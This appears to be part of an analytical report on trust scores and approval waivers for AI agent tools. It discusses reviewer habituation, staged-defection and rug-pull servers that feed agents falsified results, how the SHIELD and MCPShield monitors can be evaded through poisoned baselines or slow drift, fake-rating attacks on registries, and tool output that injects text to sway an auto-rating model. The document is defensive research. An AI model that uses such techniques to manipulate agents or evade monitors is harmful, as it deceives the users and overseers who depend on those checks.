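Registries can also copy scores from each other. Suppose one registry has 48 successes in 50 calls for a receipt reader, and two others import those counts. A company that adds up all three gets 144 successes in 150 calls. The lower bound on the success rate rises from 0.88 to 0.92, although nobody has made another call. Storing the origin of each count, with call identifiers where possible, lets the company remove the duplicates. Removing them is harder with a bare score, because it doesn't include a record of which calls went into it.

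### How approval habits change

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

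Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when they see trouble. This is plausible, but interruptions reveal only the problems people notice. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Neither reason shows that users would notice a file going to the wrong server. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since those who disliked the tool probably left. And because manual approval was the default, some of the change is just people adjusting their settings.

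Stronger evidence on attention comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

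The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about damage, and Anthropic was using the results to argue for replacing prompts with its classifier. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of how carefully they read them, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that people read requests when there are few of them and each one matters.

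Even if the 13.6 percent figure is only roughly right, it would undermine a ledger that counts approvals. Taneja and Weber's ledger requires 59 approvals in a row before ordinary shell commands can run unattended. If 5 percent of an agent's commands are bad and the reviewer catches them all, the agent has a 5 percent chance of getting 59 straight approvals on its first try. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 percent of the bad commands, that chance rises to 67 percent.

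Similar changes appear over months in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, over about seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. These figures are low partly because many reviews contain only comments. Between the tenth of reviews done with the least experience and the tenth done with the most, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

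Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified learning, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code improved and they found fewer problems. All four agents in the detailed analysis received updates during the year, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. The experiment with planted commands doesn't have this problem because the right answer was known.

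### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a random audit. The host picks a fixed share of all calls for review, regardless of the tool's score, and the reviewer doesn't see the score. The next table shows what audits of invoice-export would achieve at 1,000 calls a year and a dollar per review, assuming reviewers catch all the harm in the calls they check.

| Share audited | Yearly cost | Chance of finding harm if 2% of calls do harm | 95% limit on harm rate if none is found |
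|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.3% |
| 10% | $100 | 87% | 3% |
| 5% | $50 | 64% | 6% |
| 1% | $10 | 18% | 26% |

Auditing 10 percent of calls would probably reveal a tool that does harm in one call out of 50. Audits are of little use against rare harm, since 100 reviews would miss a harm rate of 0.3 percent about three times out of four. Auditors can also get careless. The company can measure how much harm they catch by planting a few fake bad exports, as in Anthropic's experiment. It can then estimate total harm by dividing the harm found by both the catch rate and the review share. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. According to *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI*, an article on the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi propose that people state their reasons before they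 approve something. This takes time and would annoy people if it applied to every small action, so it is better suited to a small random sample.

To counter the selection loop, the company could send copies of 5 percent of requests to the less-used tool, B, in a sandbox, compare the results, and discard the copies. B would then get about 50 trials per 1,000 calls, and its estimated success rate would rise from 33 percent to about 87 percent. However, the company pays for the extra calls and shares its data with a tool it trusts less, and a sandbox can't fully test a tool that makes payments. Thompson sampling explores without a fixed quota. After B's one failure, a random draw from its distribution would still exceed A's 90 percent about once in 100 draws, so the agent would soon try B again. But these trials use real tasks, some of which will fail.

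Decay helps only in a limited way. If old results fade, B's estimate moves from 33 percent back toward 50, which is still far below A's. Decay also doesn't correct a biased record. In Nipu and colleagues' system for scoring agents, the rate of forgetting affects how fast trust settles but not the level it reaches. With failures counted three times, a tool that does harm in 2 percent of calls should settle at 0.94. If reduced review cuts recorded harm to 0.2 percent, it settles at 0.99 however quickly old results fade. Decay does help if it applies only to reviewed calls, because the amount of evidence then shrinks over time and a policy that uses a lower bound will bring reviews back. The drawback is repeated reviews of tools that people rarely use.

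A cap limits the effect of trust, for instance by keeping the review share at or above 10 percent. In the example with 2 percent harm, the recorded rate would then fall no lower than 0.2 percent. That figure is still wrong, but the company keeps doing enough reviews to correct it. The disadvantage is that the company must keep reviewing even an excellent tool indefinitely.

The company can also keep separate stores for health and trust. Every call updates the health estimate, since software can check whether the file is valid. Only reviewed calls and outside evidence, such as a code audit, update the trust store. Ten thousand unreviewed successes would then improve the tool's health estimate without affecting its permissions. Trust grows much more slowly this way, and someone has to decide which store each kind of evidence belongs in.

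The purpose of calculating trust is to reduce review. Anthropic similarly argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. That is a good argument against reviewing everything, but it doesn't justify counting unreviewed calls as harmless. Auditing 10 percent of the calls that would otherwise skip review keeps nine tenths of the savings and still produces a fair estimate.

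But the estimate may be too uncertain to support the waiver. Suppose the company requires 600 harmless exports in the past year to keep the waiver for invoice-export. If unreviewed calls count, the company will keep renewing the waiver as long as the tool is used enough. If only reviewed calls count, auditing 10 percent of exports yields 100 a year, and the waiver lapses once the original reviews are more than a year old. Reviewing 600 exports a year would preserve the waiver but save only 40 percent of the review work. The company could let older reviews count while the code hash stays the same, which is reasonable if the tool's environment hasn't changed much. It could also have a sandbox check every export for unlisted destinations, so that unreviewed calls provide evidence about that one kind of harm.

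## Staged defection and falsified histories

The company waives approval for ordinary exports once a version of invoice-export has more than 600 harmless calls. A dishonest supplier who knows this rule knows how many harmless calls the tool needs before employees stop checking those exports. In a staged defection, a tool or server works as described until people rely on it, then does harm. A supplier who doesn't want to wait can falsify the history instead, for example by sending invented reports to a registry that many companies share.

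### The price of a good record

Suppose each export costs the supplier one cent in computing. A record of 600 harmless calls then costs 6 dollars. If the supplier gains what the company loses, 200 dollars for an ordinary export, a single betrayal brings in about 33 times the cost of the record.

Requiring more calls for more dangerous exports doesn't change this. Under the expected-loss test, the company requires 3L/c harmless calls, where L is the possible loss and c is the cost of a review. If each honest call costs the supplier k, the whole record costs 3Lk/c, and one betrayal pays if

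3Lk/c < L, or k < c/3

The loss L cancels out, because a higher L raises the price of the record and the gain from betrayal in the same proportion. With a one-dollar review, betrayal is profitable whenever an honest call costs the supplier less than about 33 cents. The expected-loss test suits accidents, because their frequency doesn't depend on what anyone gains from them.

The supplier can also steal repeatedly. If random audits catch one harmful call in ten, the supplier will make ten on average, including the one that is caught, and gain 2,000 dollars. To make the record cost the supplier that much, the company would have to require 200,000 harmless calls.

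A supplier with a real business has more to lose. If exposure would cost it F in future profits, and each harmful call has a probability q of exposing it, a single betrayal that gains G is profitable only if G is greater than qF. With 1,000 customers who each bring in 50 dollars of profit a year, one lost year costs 50,000 dollars. At a 10 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss is 5,000 dollars, more than the 200 it could gain from one export. But the supplier could betray all 1,000 customers on the same day and gain 200,000 dollars. The deterrent also disappears if the supplier plans to close or never had much business. The developer of postmark-mcp, whose clean versions covered only about two days, had little to lose.

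The company could keep its threshold secret. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, a private threshold that each party sets for its own situation. A supplier that doesn't know the threshold might defect too early, while an employee is still checking, but waiting twice as long would cost it just another 6 dollars. It may also notice that exports have started to arrive at night, when nobody is there to approve them. Some thresholds are public anyway, such as Missy's, whose documented rules count a new tool as "Highly trusted" after only 30 successes in a row.

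*Intelligent AI Delegation* also warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. A tool could do the same by rejecting difficult exports as invalid requests, since a registry might attribute those failures to the calling model.

The company has more control over what a supplier gains from a good record than over what it takes to build one. If the waiver covers only one month's invoices and a sandbox blocks every destination except the archive, the supplier gains little by earning the waiver.

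### Servers that turn harmful during a session

Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested how agents respond to a staged defection. Their simulated server returns unaltered results until a certain call, which they name the trust horizon, and altered results from then on. Only the number of calls triggers the change. Because the tool's description, schema and permissions stay the same, a scan before first use would find nothing wrong.

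The test has 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine attack variants and four domains: financial analysis, navigation, browser automation and code repositories. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, worked on them in sessions of up to 15 tool calls. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false version, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation. The success rates exclude sessions in which the agent never received an altered result. On average, 69.5 percent of attacks succeeded, ranging from 60.2 percent against GPT-5 to 74.1 percent against GPT-4.1.

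They also built SHIELD, a defense that checks each result before the agent reads it. SHIELD learns what is normal from the server's early responses, then looks for missing or empty fields that were previously filled, and for numbers and record counts outside the earlier range. A language model can also judge whether a result is plausible, though the main findings rely on the simpler checks. If SHIELD blocks a result, the agent gets an error message instead. With SHIELD, the average success rate of attacks fell to 42.7 percent. The table shows five of the nine variants.

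| What the server does after the switch | Attacks that succeed without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Returns real data about the wrong company, place or repository (entity spoofing) | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Removes labels that mark data as private | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Imitates an authorization failure and drops restrictions on using the data | 94.3% | 40.0% |
| Reverses a result, such as "pass" to "fail" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
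| Shifts values a little more with each call | 77.1% | 40.5% |

Entity spoofing is hard to detect because the data is genuine and in the right format. If invoice-export returned another customer's September invoices, the file would pass every check on its structure. SHIELD also did almost nothing against servers that withheld data, since it can detect an empty result but can't supply what is missing. In the repository tasks, where responses are long and have many fields, SHIELD lowered attack success only from 70.0 to 64.7 percent.

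SHIELD wrongly flagged an average of 7.7 percent of harmless results. It may also perform worse against unfamiliar attacks, because the researchers used their own list of attack variants to choose which suspicious fields it looks for.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the honest phase makes the agent vulnerable, since a model would refuse the same manipulation far more easily on the first call. They report no run in which the server alters results from the start, though their model of the attack allows for one, so the claim about built-up trust is untested. Many of the successes can also be explained without it, because an agent that receives a false share price usually can't tell that it is false, whether on the first call or the tenth. Most attempts to make the agent reach for secrets such as passwords failed, even though they followed the same honest phase. One variant succeeded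 in only 5 to 11 percent of sessions, depending on the model.

This experiment covers only the agent's own trust in the server within a single session. No registry kept a history, and the server gained no new permissions by behaving well. The tasks mostly involved reading data, and none included an irreversible action such as a payment. A registry's waiver could make a defection more damaging by removing a person who might have noticed it, but the experiment doesn't measure that effect.

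### Comparing a server with its own past

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, combine a history with two other defenses. The system works in this order:

1. **Probing.** Before the first real use, a language model invents test arguments, calls the server's tools with them, and checks whether the results fit the tools' descriptions.
2. **Contained execution.** During each call, a sandbox limits the files and network destinations the server can reach, and logs what it does.
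3. **Comparison with the past.** The first five calls form a baseline. After every three further calls, a model compares recent behavior with it and rates the change from 1 to 5. The system rejects the server if the rating is too high.

The researchers tested the system on several kinds of attack, including 16 versions of a rug pull, in which a server switches to harmful behavior after the user has accepted it. One server offers weather tools and switches at a random point between the 5th and 15th calls. Without the system, all the rug pulls succeeded against all six models. The table shows the percentage that each stage stopped and how often the system wrongly flagged harmless servers.

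| Model | Rug pulls stopped | By probing | By containment | By comparison with the past | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.3 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 14.6 | 54.2 | 26.7 | 3.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 78.5 | 2.4 | 58.3 | 17.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.5 | 33.8 | 46.3 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 83.7 | 22.4 | 43.6 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.2 | 23.8 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 29.4 |

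Containment stopped the most attacks for every model except GPT-4o mini, but like other sandboxing, it doesn't work for remote tools. Probing stopped surprisingly many servers that were supposed to look harmless at first. The test calls may have caused some servers to switch to malicious behavior early, or the models may have objected to something else about the servers.

The comparison with the past stopped only 1.4 to 26.7 percent of the attacks, but this understates its value because it checks only the attacks that the earlier stages missed. Of those, it stopped about 14 percent with GPT-4o mini and 88 percent with DeepSeek. It also reacts late, since a server that switches just after one comparison can make several harmful calls before the next.

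The false alarms matter because most servers are probably harmless. If one server in 100 were malicious, only about 5 percent of the servers flagged with DeepSeek would be malicious, compared with 28 percent for GPT-4o mini, even though DeepSeek stopped more attacks. The false-alarm rates are rough. For most models they are multiples of 5.9 percentage points, which suggests that the test used only about 17 harmless servers.

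### When the baseline is wrong

SHIELD and MCPShield both use a server's early behavior as the baseline for what is normal, so the server's operator has some control over that baseline. If invoice-export sends a copy of each file to the supplier from the very first export, the copying becomes part of the baseline, and the monitor would raise an alarm only if it stopped. A server whose early results vary widely also gets a wide normal range, and later changes can stay within it.

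Slow change is another problem for monitors that keep updating their baseline. Suppose the company's monitor flags an export that sends over 50 percent more data per invoice than the previous month's average. If the amount grows by 5 percent a month, the monitor never flags it, although after two years the export sends more than three times as much data per invoice. A monitor that kept the original baseline would flag the export in the ninth month, but it would also flag legitimate changes, such as extra fields that a new tax rule requires.

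Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that delaying a defection can also hurt the attacker. A server that behaves honestly during testing gives the monitor a clean baseline, which makes a sudden switch stand out. Whether a defection escapes detection depends on when it starts, when the monitor learned its baseline and how gradual the change is. They leave measuring this to future work.

The company can rely less on the supplier's early behavior by also using standards from other sources. It can declare the archive the only permitted destination, so that a copy sent elsewhere triggers an alarm even on the first day. It can also estimate how large a file with 212 invoices should be. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing a server's behavior with what other users have seen. That would help if the supplier treated one customer differently from the rest, but the company would have to trust the other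 users' reports.

### False reports in shared registries

A shared registry would let the company learn from other customers' exports before it makes any of its own with version 1.5. In *We Scored 14,800+ MCP Servers on Behavioral Trust. Here's What We Found*, Kumar describes such a service, Dominion Observatory, which he helped to build. He says it scores more than 14,800 MCP servers on their success rates, response times, availability and sudden changes in behavior. Agents can look up a server's score before they call it and report the outcome afterward. A score below a threshold can also delay payment to the server.

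All of these claims come from the service's maker, and most of the measures concern health, not safety. Kumar also doesn't explain how the service would recognize false reports, although linking scores to payments creates a motive for them. A supplier could delay a rival's income by reporting failures that never happened.

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, tested the effects of such reports. Their shared registry, Cairn, lets agents rate tools, data sources and other agents from 0 to 1. It combines the ratings in a Beta estimate and pulls the result toward 0.5 when there is little evidence. One rating of zero lowers a new entry's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. Each rating loses half its weight every three days.

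The researchers simulated a group of agents that use and rate each other, some of them dishonestly:

- Slanderers, who gave everyone else a zero, did almost no damage while they were a minority. As their number approached that of the honest raters, the registry began to flag nearly all honest agents as bad.
- Colluders, who praised each other and gave outsiders zeros, were also detectable only while they were a minority.
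- Agents that answered correctly at first and then always wrongly lost their good scores in 95 percent of cases within the simulated period, and in the rest when the simulation ran longer.

The last result is encouraging for staged defection, but in the simulation every user could see that an answer was wrong, which isn't true of secret copying. Forgetting is also a problem, because as the bad ratings fade, other agents start using the defector again, and some get wrong answers before its score falls a second time.

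In a real registry, an attacker may also have few honest reports to outvote. Cairn's live data held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, or about four each, so five false ratings could outnumber the honest ones for a typical entry. After a month, a rating has about a thousandth of its original weight, so an attacker has to outnumber only the recent ratings. But false ratings lose weight just as quickly, so the attacker must keep sending them.

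A tool can even cause an honest user to submit a false report. Cairn can collect ratings automatically by having a small language model read an excerpt of each result. A malicious tool could include text in its output that gets this model to rate it highly, and the false report would come from a real customer. Chard and colleagues instruct the model to give such attempts a zero, but this works only when the model detects them.

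### The cost of fake reviewers

An honest majority of reviewers offers little protection against a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many reviewers. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured how common this is under ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on public blockchains. They collected every ERC-8004 rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The ratings are of agents, but a tool registry with equally open rules would have the same weaknesses.

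| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings without evidence of payment or a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a new account and rate the agent from it. The researchers flagged reviewers as coordinated when they could trace the accounts' first funds to a common source. Unrelated people may get their first funds from the same exchange, so a common source doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, and the true shares of coordinated reviewers could be lower.

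Attacks are cheap partly because most agents have so few ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the highest possible rating is 100, the number of perfect ratings needed to reach an average of 90 is

n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90)

An agent with 50 ratings and an average of 80 would need 50 fake ratings, which would cost about 14 cents on Base. The median agent needed only one. The standard doesn't limit ratings to 100, so one extreme rating can also ruin an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

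The standard's designers warn against averaging all ratings and expect users to choose which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues reply that no system for rating the reviewers exists yet. They recommend using a median or trimmed average, limiting the range of ratings, and capping the influence of each reviewer or group of reviewers with common funding. A median would keep the single extreme rating from distorting the result, but fake reviewers could still control it once they made up about half of all reviewers.

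### A new name after misconduct

A supplier can also abandon a bad record by registering its tool again under another name. This benefits the supplier in any registry where misconduct can push a score below the starting score for new tools. In Missy, a tool that has fallen to 100 points would return to 500 under a new name. Cairn gives an unrated tool a score of 0.5 but also reports zero confidence, so a user can treat the tool as unknown rather than average.

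A registry can remove the incentive by giving newcomers no more trust than a tool with a confirmed violation. The company's policy already does this for approvals. The supplier would then have to earn a new record, though this costs only another 6 dollars. The burden on honest newcomers is larger, because their customers must pay for 600 reviews before the waiver applies.

An attacker may also buy a good reputation. Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a transferable token, so its owner can sell it with its existing ratings attached. A registry could reset the record after a transfer, but buying the company that owns the identity would not trigger a reset, because the registered owner stays the same.

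### Receipts, reviewer weights and deposits

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a combination of defenses for markets where AI agents sell software work. The paper presents a design without experiments, and the design scores agents rather than tools. Similar defenses for a tool registry would address some of the problems but not others.

| Problem | Signed receipts | Weighted reporters | Costly identities |
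|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of calls that never happened | Prevent most | Reduce their influence | Raise the cost |
| A supplier's own fake customers | Little help, as the calls are real | Help if the registry can tell who is independent | Raise the cost |
| Slander by a real customer | No help | Limit the damage | Little help |
| A new name after misconduct | No help | No help | Help if the supplier loses a deposit |
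| Staged defection | No help | No help | Help if the expected penalty exceeds the gain |
| Theft that nobody notices | No help | No help | No help |

A signed receipt shows that a particular customer called a particular tool, but not that the customer's report about the call is true. A supplier can call its own tool from fake customer accounts and collect genuine receipts, and any fees it pays mostly return to it. If the supplier's server issues the receipts, the supplier can withhold one from a customer it has cheated, who then can't file a valid complaint. Payment records avoid this last problem because they don't depend on the supplier's cooperation.

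The registry's operator can cheat too. Chishti and colleagues note that signatures show who wrote a log entry but don't stop the operator from deleting entries. They propose storing proofs of the log on a blockchain so that no single participant controls them. A deletion would then leave a trace, but a report that the operator never accepted might not.

Weighting gives more influence to reporters and checks with a good record. In an example from Chishti and colleagues, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks confirmed by automated tests and ten security tasks checked only by scanners. Another has completed 30 security audits reviewed by experts. Their system would choose the second agent for a security audit despite its shorter record. Similarly, 30 invoice-export runs monitored in a sandbox could count for more than 1,000 reports that the tool produced a valid file.

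But a reporter can exploit the weights by submitting accurate reports until it has influence and then lying about one important tool, which is staged defection by a reviewer. An agent and the person who verifies its work can also agree to approve each other's claims. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning verifiers at random and having other verifiers repeat important checks. Random assignment makes collusion harder to arrange, unless the same party controls a large share of the verifiers.

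A deposit that the supplier loses after misconduct directly reduces the expected gain from betrayal. If a harmful call earns the supplier 200 dollars and has a 10 percent chance of exposure, the deposit must be more than 2,000 dollars to make a single betrayal unprofitable. If the supplier betrays 1,000 customers on the same day, exposure is almost certain, but the deposit would still have to exceed 200,000 dollars, which few small developers could afford. Deposits also make false accusations more damaging, because an honest supplier can lose money, so someone has to investigate before the registry takes the deposit.

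The company can limit its exposure by using shared reports only to rank tools or to add reviews, so that fake positive reports can't remove the need for an employee's approval. If enough customers report an undeclared upload, the registry could suspend the waiver and require an employee to approve each export again. It shouldn't automatically block the tool for this, because a rival could then stop the company's exports with a few false reports. If the registry only suspended the waiver, those reports would cost the company a dollar per export until someone investigated them.
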